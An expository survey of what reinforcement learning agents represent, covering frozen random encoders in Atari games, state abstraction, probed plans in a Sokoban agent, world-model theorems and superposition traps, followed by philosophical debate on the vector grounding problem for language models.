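The simplest agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state. A standard method, Q-learning, updates one entry after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the update. For example, in a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3, reaching cell 3 earns a reward of 1 and ends the walk. The table starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first walk, only the entry for moving right from cell 2 changes, to 0.5. On the second, the entry for moving right from cell 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the entry for moving right from cell 2 rises to 0.75. After many walks, the entries for cells 1 and 2 approach 0.9 and 1, respectively.

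The values in the finished table depend on training, but the agent has learned no perception, because the designer supplies the cell number. It is also hard to find a concept in the table, because each entry applies to only one state. A filled-in entry for cell 2 doesn't help the agent in a cell it has never visited.

Tables with an entry for each state don't work for pixels. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels and 128 possible colours, so the number of possible screens has about 70,800 digits. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) gives the rapid growth in states as dimensions are added, known as the curse of dimensionality, as one reason researchers moved on from tables.

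A linear agent avoids the problem by describing each screen with a list of features φ and estimating

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Training adjusts only the weights θ. The designer chooses the features, and so decides what the agent can perceive. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a benchmark, tested several feature sets. One recorded which colours appeared in each part of the screen, and another came from random projections of the screen. A third used the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead of the screen.

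These agents played poorly. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reported much better results from DQN, a network that learned its own features, and this seemed to show the value of learned perception. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues asked how much of DQN's success came from learning and how much from its design. DQN is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole screen, so it can respond to a bullet near an alien wherever the pair appears.

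Liang and colleagues gave a linear agent a similar ability by hand. Their almost 6.9 million features recorded facts such as "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", regardless of position. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent averaged 4.9, compared with −19.2 for the best earlier linear features in the benchmark. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, it averaged 13.5, compared with 5.2. After they added features for movement and better object detection, the agent became competitive with DQN. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the two as comparable in several games.

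Liang and colleagues concluded that the general form of DQN's features may often matter more than the particular features it learns. An untrained convolutional network has that same general form, so even with random filters it contains some of the designer's knowledge about images.

### Freezing the encoder

The direct test is to leave the encoder at its random starting values and train only the layers after it. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between inputs, which gives some reason to expect this to work. In the first results, from *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021), frozen random encoders used as a baseline did much worse than trained ones in four Atari games. In Breakout, the random encoder responded most strongly to the bricks, and a fully trained encoder did so near the ball.

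Chen and colleagues cited this result when they called random encoders "ineffective". But in their own experiments, the regions that an encoder responded to changed mainly in the first 20% of training, and freezing the encoder after that did not lower the agents' scores. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) found random encoders useful for a more limited purpose, judging how similar a state is to earlier ones so that an agent can seek out new states. It did not claim that agents could do without learned representations.

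In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Norton used a frozen encoder with three convolutional layers to turn four stacked frames into 3,136 numbers. Only the parts after the encoder were trainable: two layers of 64 units, followed by separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate.

Some of the agents trained and played with "sticky actions", in which the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Without sticky actions, an agent can do well partly by repeating a fixed routine. The table gives each agent's test scores under the conditions in place at the end of its training.

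| Game | Sticky actions in training | Frozen random encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | None | 16.3 to 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Pong | Phased in | 14.1 to 18.7 | 14.4 to 20.6 |
| Breakout | None | 221 to 351 | – |
| Breakout | Phased in | 49 to 63 | – |
| Breakout | From the start | about 3 | 298 |

Agents with random encoders became expert at Pong, and at Breakout without sticky actions, but they learned very slowly. In Pong without sticky actions, they needed 45 to 125 million steps to reach an average score of zero, while agents with a trained encoder needed under 5 million. The three Breakout agents trained for 400 to 853 million steps.

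The Breakout scores also seem to depend partly on repeating a routine. When Norton turned on sticky actions for the three agents that had trained without them, two fell from 351 and 303 to 26, and the third fell from 221 to 130. The agent with a trained encoder had learned under sticky actions, so its score doesn't show how the same change would affect a trained encoder. Stooke and colleagues used sticky actions at the same rate throughout, which may partly explain why their random encoders did so badly. Pong is better evidence that an agent can act well without learned perception, because some agents with frozen encoders played it well even with sticky actions. But only about three of roughly twenty random encoders had passed an early screening in that setting, so the successful ones were selected.

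Success also depended on the training software. In a second program, only 4 of 16 random encoders led to any learning in Pong. With different starting values for the policy and value outputs, 4 of 15 did, and none of those four had worked before. All the agents from this program whose scores Norton lists finished below zero. In Breakout, frozen encoders failed entirely in the second program, while a trained encoder scored about 143. Trained encoders could also fail. In the first program, only 2 of 14 reached expert play in Pong when Norton phased in sticky actions.

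A high score is evidence of perception only if the game requires perception. Norton also tested Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best score. In one agent with a frozen encoder, no unit was active in either of the layers after the encoder, so the agent did not use the screen to choose its actions. It still scored 21.1, compared with about 33.5 for experts.

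### The trouble with a bright background

Few of the 64 units in the first trained layer stayed active when the encoder was frozen. In the July study, Norton treated the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity. In November, Norton withdrew that conclusion in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) and attributed the inactivity largely to a simpler cause.

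Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes. It contributes the same large amount to the encoder's output on every screen, while the ball and paddles contribute small differences. Norton measures this imbalance with a ratio called the offset:

offset = length of the average output vector / √(sum of the variances of its entries)

Suppose an encoder turns two screens into (10, 9) and (10, 11). The average is (10, 10), which has length 14.1, and the variances are 0 and 1, so the offset is 14.1. A ReLU unit with weights −0.5 and 0.2 and no added constant gets sums of −3.2 and −2.8, so it outputs zero for both screens. Slight changes to its weights leave the output at zero, so training gets no signal for adjusting them, and the unit is dead. Subtracting the average from both vectors gives (0, −1) and (0, 1). The same unit's sums are then −0.2 and 0.2, so its outputs for the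 two screens differ: 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

A random encoder does little to correct the imbalance, because its filters treat the background and the differences alike. In Pong, the offset was 25 for the raw pixels and had a median of 27.5 across 24 random encoders. Large training steps can kill more units. Each unit in the layer after the encoder has 3,136 inputs, so many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the unit's sum. Norton considers the evidence for this second cause weaker.

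The remedy, which Norton calls centring, was to subtract the average screen from every screen before the encoder received it. Each of six random encoders was the starting point for four kinds of agent, which combined a frozen or trained encoder with centred or unaltered screens. All agents trained for 50 million steps without sticky actions.

| Encoder | Screens | Live units in Pong, of 64 | Million steps to a Pong score of 18 | Average training score in Breakout |
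|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Unaltered | 3 to 6 | Not reached | 15 to 27 |
| Frozen | Centred | 59 to 63 | 3.3 to 4.6 | 21 to 24 |
| Trained | Unaltered | 63 to 64 | 2.8 to 4.6 | 219 to 241 |
| Trained | Centred | 64 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 226 to 254 |

In Pong, centring the screens let the frozen encoders match trained encoders that were given unaltered screens. When both were given centred screens, the frozen encoders took 1.4 to 2.3 times as many steps as the trained ones. This second comparison used single runs, and repeated runs of one encoder could differ by a factor of 1.8, so the smaller ratios may be due to chance.

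Norton also changed the offset without changing the screens, by adding a fixed vector to the encoder's output. Lowering the offset this way left 56 to 63 units alive, and raising it left two or three. This supports the explanation, although both methods also changed the overall size of the layer's inputs.

Dead units can't fully explain the slow learning. The July agents became experts at Pong with between 3 and 8 live units. When Norton made the training steps for that layer 49 times smaller, 34 to 41 units survived, but no agent reached even a score of zero in 50 million steps. Smaller steps may themselves slow learning, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of dead units. A large offset may also hamper the units that survive. In the example, any change to the first weight moves the unit's sum by the same amount for both screens, so it doesn't help separate them.

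The slow agents had information about the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Norton fitted weighted sums of the frozen encoder's outputs to these positions, and on unaltered screens the sums accounted for 83% to 98.5% of the variation. Although the positions could be decoded this simply, the agents took a very long time to learn to use them.

*Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023) reports a similar gap in a game where a block must jump when it is 14 pixels from an obstacle. An encoder was trained on some versions of the game, then frozen and used on others. A linear classifier could predict the right action from the frozen encoder's output every time, but agents using that encoder did worse than agents that learned a new one from scratch. Further training moved the encoder's outputs closer together for screens that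 required the same action. Among each screen's five nearest neighbours, the share requiring the same action as that screen rose from 91% to 99%, compared with 83% for a random encoder.

Trained encoders in Norton's experiment also reduced the offset by themselves, from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4 on unaltered Pong screens. A designer can do this by subtracting one picture. Norton did not test whether the reduction made the agents learn faster.

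No such shortcut worked in Breakout, where centring left more units alive but the frozen encoders remained about 200 points behind. Centring did not remove all of the offset, and Norton could not say whether the remaining offset or another property of random encoders kept the scores low.

### Where perception ends

Agents can therefore play Pong at an expert level without a trained encoder, and can score highly in Breakout given enough steps and no sticky actions. These agents may still have learned to perceive, because training adjusted all the layers after the encoder, which held 72.5% of the parameters in the July study. A weighted sum of the encoder's outputs approximates the ball's position, and each unit in the first trained layer computes a weighted sum of those outputs. That layer may well have learned to locate the ball, in which case freezing the encoder just moved the learning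 to the next layer. The agent with a table is a clearer case of acting without learned perception, because it receives the state directly.

Centring also depends on help from outside the network. A designer has to choose it, and the average screen is computed from a saved collection of game screens. Like a tokeniser, this average is fitted to data before the network trains, but without using rewards.

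Pong requires little perception. Norton estimates that about five quantities describe it, namely the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions and the position of the agent's paddle. Perception may matter more in visually richer scenes. When Arnold and Sha's agents navigated photorealistic indoor scenes, a frozen encoder trained to classify photographs worked better than one learned from scratch. They did not report results for a frozen random encoder on this task, and Norton's agents played only Atari games.

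## What do trained reinforcement learning agents come to represent?

An agent can play Pong well with a random encoder because the layers after it learn. In most agents, though, reward trains the whole network, and its representation only has to support good choices. Two screens may have similar representations if the same action is best for both, even if a person could easily tell them apart.

### What an agent can afford to ignore

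A state abstraction is a function φ that sorts states into groups, so that an agent using it knows only which group it is in. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard measure of how much this costs. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The abstraction is ε-approximate if, whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂),

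|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

An earlier theorem then guarantees that an agent that sees only the groups loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible return.

For example, take a room of two by two cells whose walls may be red or blue. Reaching the bottom right cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The colour affects neither movement nor reward. With γ = 0.9, the values of Q* are the same for both colours:

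| Cell | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Top right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Bottom left | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

There are six states, one for each combination of three cells and two colours. Dropping the colour leaves three groups, one per cell, with ε = 0, so the agent can ignore colour without loss.

Merging cells is riskier. Moving down is a best action in both top cells, so an agent that couldn't tell them apart could still take a shortest route. But the best returns from these cells are 0.9 and 1, so the agent could no longer predict its return exactly. The top right and bottom left cells have the opposite problem. Their best returns are equal, but an agent that moved down in both would stay in the bottom left cell forever. An agent that both chooses actions and estimates values therefore needs to distinguish all three cells.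 (The guarantee can be very loose. Merging the top cells gives ε = 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of 20, although no return in this room exceeds 1.)

A network can keep details that it doesn't need to earn reward. Suppose the encoder stores the wall colour in one entry of its vector and the next layer multiplies that entry by zero. The colour then has no effect on the output, so the reward provides no training signal to change how the encoder represents it, though a penalty on large parameters might slowly erase it. Arnold and Sha found that training tends to draw together the representations of screens that require the same action, but this need not remove every such detail.

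Raman and colleagues treat concepts as a special case of state abstraction. Their agents first answer a short list of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether a paddle is past a certain point, and then choose an action from the answers alone. If such properties count as concepts, these agents are concept-mediated by design. The choice of questions affects how much reward an agent earns. In one example, four states form a loop, and states 1 and 3 give a reward. An agent whose only question is whether its state's number is even earns 9.5 on average, while one whose only question is whether the number is divisible by three earns 9.1.

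Ordinary agents have no such bottleneck, and the states they group together to earn a reward may have little else in common. Dharmakīrti would have counted "states where moving down works best" as a concept, much like "plants that lower fever". Under the middle definition, the grouping would count only if it were also useful for other tasks.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, with no built-in model of its rules and no search procedure. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, 10 for finishing, and small penalties for taking time. After 250 million steps,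 it solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

The agent's network has three recurrent layers. Each keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 grid and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts, each of which assigns every square one of five labels:

- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square (up, down, left or right), or "never".
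- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".

Both concern the agent's own future, so the experimenters could fill in the correct labels only after it had finished a puzzle.

They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. The smallest probe read only the 32 numbers for the square in question. For comparison, other probes read the same part of the board directly. The table gives the F1 scores for the four directions at the agent's second layer.

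| What the probe read | Box push direction | Agent approach direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.83 |
| One square of the board | 0–0.31 | 0–0.23 |
| Activations for 3 × 3 squares | 0.93–0.94 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.35 |

The board is a weak control because even random layers would bring information from distant squares to each position. An untrained agent would also be an awkward control, since it moves largely at random and its moves are hard to predict. The study's closest comparison is with the same agent early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps and trained new probes on each copy. The probes' scores rose mostly near the start, and as they rose, the agent also began to solve more puzzles when given extra time before its first move.

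When the experimenters drew the decoded labels as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, it first routed two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. The routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent wait. In some puzzles, the obvious first push would block a corridor. The agent solved at least half of these without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to solve at least half when it was fourteen squares long. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the convolutional filters of a Sokoban agent to explain how such planning works.

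The agent's plan seems to be closer to a map than to a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Even with an entire layer as input, probes for the move the agent would make a given number of steps later did only a little better than probes that read the board.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues altered these representations to test whether the agent used them. A probe has a vector for each label, and adding that vector to the activations at a square pushes the agent towards representing that label there. They designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved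 the puzzle by the long route.

| Layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe's. Their success varied greatly from one set to another, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. Still, the probe's vectors worked much better, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. Adding suitable vectors also let the agent immediately solve some puzzles from another set that it always failed without extra time, a result that is harder to explain as mere disturbance.

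These results are strong evidence of causal use, the hardest of the four tests for having a concept. The agent also does well on independence from context. The same small probe works on every square, and the agent formed sensible routes in puzzles with five or six boxes and even in puzzles where it was absent from the board. This independence comes partly from the network's convolutional design.

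The evidence on recombination is more limited. The agent can assemble familiar directions into new routes, but Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for the two concepts, so their results don't show that "left" for a box and "left" for the agent have anything in common. The evidence for reuse is weakest, since the agent plays only one game. A similar agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man showed little sign of the approach concept as originally defined. Probes could decode a version limited to the next 16 steps, but Bush and colleagues suspect that even this version only correlates with what the agent uses.

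The agent therefore has something close to a concept in the middle sense, specialised for Sokoban. The experiments don't show that its processing is wholly concept-mediated, because nobody held the plan fixed while changing the rest of the board.

### A model of the world in the policy

The Sokoban agent learned to predict the effects of its actions, although nothing in its design required this. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must learn a world model, which they define as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

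The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal as an input, and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It is then possible to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

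|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for agents competent to depth 101 and 0.0068 for agents competent to depth 10,001. The error can still be large relative to a very small probability, so an agent may not represent rare events accurately.

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is to bet correctly on whether the door will open at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times. Each bet begins with a different action, so the robot's first action reveals its choice.

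| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

A perfect agent switches at r = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. If the agent is allowed to fall 40% short of the best possible chance of success, either choice is acceptable at r = 2, so the estimate could be 0.2 or 0.3. More pushes give a finer scale, which is why the theorem needs long goals. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

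Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average. The average error also fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two of these assumptions, that agents act deterministically and see all of their surroundings, exclude many real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, but its bound is looser and it has a stricter requirement that δ be below ½. This requirement is needed because an agent that answers every either-or question by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing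 about its surroundings. For the door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error limit rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

The result for partial observation is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and an agent that moves at random will eventually push the door often enough. The agent's only real decision is which bet to take at the start, and it must know the odds to choose well. It may then win the bet without ever finding out that it won. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

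Cifuentes also showed that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't act at random. The robot could choose between betting that the door will open once and betting that it will stay shut s times in a row. If the robot gives the door a 30% chance of opening, it should prefer the bet on three failures (0.343) to the bet on one opening, but prefer one opening to four failures (0.240). These two choices alone are enough to narrow that probability to between 0.276 and 0.318.

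### A model without concepts

The theorem concerns which action the agent takes for each goal and history, not how the agent chooses it. The bets would recover an accurate world model even from a gigantic table that lists a good action for every case, though no entry in the table represents a probability or a door. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They add that a network's activations must also encode the model, since the network computes its actions from them. But the activations may encode the model only in the way an untrained transformer's final vector encodes its prompt, with an outside procedure doing most of the computation needed to recover it.

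The recovered model doesn't contain concepts either. It gives a probability for each combination of individual states and an action, and it doesn't have to group states into kinds such as doors or boxes. The proof also doesn't depend on training, although Richens and colleagues describe the model as learned. The choices of an equally competent agent programmed by hand would reveal the same probabilities.

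The theorem doesn't cover narrow agents. The Sokoban agent takes no goals as input, so nobody can offer it bets, and its plans are a kind of evidence the theorem doesn't supply. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to reach a desired state in the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It would behave the same way whether its best two actions succeeded 90% and 20% of the time or 20% and 10%.

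This fits the example of the coloured room. An agent that only ever has to reach one corner can ignore the colour of the walls. If it might also receive the goal of reaching a cell while the walls are red, it must distinguish the colours and, if they change, learn how they change. Each additional goal reduces how far an agent can safely merge states, and the theorem's goals can specify any state individually.

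### When behaviour preserves a poor representation

An agent's choices determine much of the data it learns from, so it may merge things that its current behaviour never requires it to separate. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can keep an agent committed to a worse choice. The problem arises from superposition, in which a network lets the directions of features overlap so that it can store more features than its vector has entries.

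Their simplest case has two actions, which we can picture as doors. Behind either door, two of three gauges are on, and the agent must report their readings after encoding them in a vector with two entries. The active gauges are either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3 behind the left door, and either 1 and 3 or 1 and 2 behind the right. The agent's reward is 0.5 for the right door and 0 for the left, minus the squared error of its reports.

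The agent has only two perpendicular directions for representing three gauges, so two gauges must overlap. An agent that always goes left never sees gauges 1 and 2 on together, and its best code gives them the same direction. If it tries the door on the right, both gauges are on half the time and their readings mix, which lowers its return by 2 on average. The table gives the average return for the best code for each door.

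| Code fitted to | Return from the left door | Return from the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right door | −1 | 0.5 |

The agent correctly judges that the right door yields less reward with its current code. Going right would become worthwhile only after the agent had done it often enough for the code to change.

Occasional visits are not enough. If the agent goes right with probability p, the best code minimises

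p·g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p)·g₂₃

where g₁₂ is the squared cosine between the directions for gauges 1 and 2, and so on. When p is small, confusing gauges 1 and 2 costs little overall, and the best code keeps them together until p reaches about 0.38. In this model, an agent that starts by going right less than about 44% of the time gradually stops doing so altogether, while one that starts above that level ends up always going right. Both improve throughout, and at every moment both have the best possible code for their current behaviour.

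Shi and colleagues proved that similar traps exist when all the features are equally common, and when the agent learns its reports separately from its code. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents of the same size that initially preferred different actions developed different overlaps and, on average, ranked the actions in opposite orders.

One remedy is to keep training on stored examples of the neglected action. Shi and colleagues proved that this works if the better action keeps enough weight in training. For the two doors, their guarantee requires a weight above 87.5%, although any weight above about 44% would work. In their experiments, access to neglected states reduced the overlap and raised returns. But returns rose even when the encoder was frozen, so some of the benefit must have come from better use of the existing representation.

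## What would make a vector be about something in the world?

The agent that always goes left stores gauges 1 and 2 along the same direction. A value along that direction might be about gauge 1, gauge 2 or whichever of them is on. Measuring the vector more precisely wouldn't show which one it is, because the question is one of grounding, or whatever connects an internal state to the thing in the world that it is about.

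### Two senses of "intrinsic meaning"

People who discuss grounding often ask whether a network's vectors have intrinsic meaning. This can mean that the vectors are about something without an outside interpreter, or without any training. (Properties that survive a change of coordinates are also called intrinsic, but that sense has nothing to do with meaning.) A road sign has meaning only because people can read it. A rat's memory of a maze is about the maze without an interpreter, but the rat had to explore the maze to form it.

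Philosophers who call meaning intrinsic usually mean that it doesn't depend on interpreters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use the term this way in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where they ask whether language models can represent the world or whether people merely read meaning into them. On the main theories, a vector that has such meaning gets it from the network's training, much as the rat's memory gets its content from the maze. The claim that vectors have intrinsic meaning is therefore compatible with the claim that all their meaning comes from training.

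### From symbols to vectors

Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If someone tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would lead to more Chinese words and never to the things they name. Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

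A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary than symbols because words with similar uses get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem still arises, because the vectors summarise patterns in text and a model trained on text has no other source of information. They call this the vector grounding problem. They illustrate it by adapting a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. Its replies may always seem sensible, but it does not know that the signals refer to things such as coconuts.

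Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | A map of Paris and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the feel of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
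| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a conversation | Asking someone to rephrase a remark |
| Epistemic | A word and stored knowledge | A symptom and the rules in a medical database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding only connect representations to other representations. They apply the same point to the senses by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network that learned to predict these recordings would connect "dog" to barking and fur. But it would have only recordings, just as a language model has only text, so something else would have to make its states about dogs.

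### Causes and functions

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) proposes a solution that combines two conditions from existing theories of mental representation. To be about something, a state must carry information about it through a suitable causal connection. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models can meet the causal condition indirectly, through text. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and text carries information about dogs because people who have met dogs wrote it. The causal chain can be long. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

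Causes alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Teleosemantic theories solve it by appealing to function. If the state persisted in evolution because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to indicate flies, and it is wrong when a bee causes it.

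Selection is an incomplete solution, as Fodor also pointed out. It rules out some candidates for what a state represents but may leave several. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that if all the small, dark, flying things around the frog are flies, evolution would have favoured the same state whether its function was to detect flies or to detect small, dark, flying things.

Training could give a network's internal states functions, as evolution does for a frog's. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the trained weights encode the functions for which training selected the model. It also notes that mutations are random, while training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This difference need not matter, because many of these theories allow learning to create functions too.

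Training a model to predict the next token selects for success at a task within language, which depends on the text rather than on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, which does depend on the world. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high predicted rankings. If an internal state survives this training because the information it carries leads to true answers, it has acquired a function that involves the world, and it misrepresents when it leads to a false answer.

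They extend the argument more tentatively to models without this stage. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board. Predicting legal moves may have given that record the function of tracking the game.

On this account, image input and a robot body matter less than one might expect. CLIP was trained on pictures and captions, but only to match them, so Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a worse candidate for reference than a text-only model trained with human feedback. Connecting a trained language model to a robot doesn't help either if the robot's successes and failures never change the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that an agent achieves reference if it learned in a virtual room where it was rewarded for picking up the named object. The case for the Sokoban agent is similar, since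 its reward depended directly on where the boxes ended up.

Once a theory specifies what a state should indicate, researchers can test whether a particular error was a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammar. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because its internal state misrepresented the subject as plural.

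### What the critics deny

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied that some words must be grounded directly. Harnad accepts that people learn most words from other words, and estimates that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But a speaker must learn those 1,000 by recognising and handling the things they name, which a model that deals only in text cannot do. A blind person can learn about colour from sighted people because the blind person's other words are already directly grounded.

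Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the chain does end in direct contact with the world, because the people who wrote the text had that contact. They and Harnad disagree about whether the system that uses the words must have the contact itself. Harnad thinks it must, because he is asking what words mean to the speaker. He says he does not know what "intrinsic meaning" is. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model understands anything, and a state could be about dogs in their sense without meaning anything to the model.

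In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues against the appeal to selection. The fly that the frog's state represents also feeds the frog, so the frog's reward for accuracy comes directly from the world. A language model's reward comes from people who compare its text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is derived from that of the raters.

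This objection is more serious if the raters are wrong. Suppose they all believe the same myth about history. Training then favours the states that produce the myth, because the raters approve of it. One could say that the function of these states is still to produce truth and the raters applied the standard badly, or equally that their function is to produce whatever raters approve. The two functions differ only where the raters err, so this is the same problem as the frog's, with "true" and "approved" in place of the fly and the bee.

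Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, because it stops firing when the fly leaves. Real fires helped cause a language model's weights, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a model to Mars, where it still suggests stepping outside for fresh air, because its states depend on text about a world and nobody has yet written the text about life on Mars.

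The example shows that the model's information is out of date, but outdated information can still refer to something. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but that map is still a map of Earth. Cojocariu also says that a language model is more like an AI-generated picture of a cat, which has no causal contact with any cat, than like a photograph. This is hard to reconcile with the later concession that a real causal chain runs from fires, through people's writing, to the model.

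Another response is to ask what gives a model's words meaning, rather than its vectors. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not said anything. By contrast, Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that language models' outputs are meaningful because they use words from an existing language, though he finds it implausible that the models are a source of mental content. On one account, which Grindrod takes from Evans, a model can use a name that others have established but can't help keep that name linked to what it names.

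Saul Kripke's theory of names supports a similar view. He held that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to the person who first received the name. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and Millière and Buckner report disagreement about whether a model needs such intentions. Koch argues that a model's design can substitute for them, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. If either is right, the word "Aristotle" in a model's output refers to Aristotle, but it wouldn't follow that any vector inside the model does.

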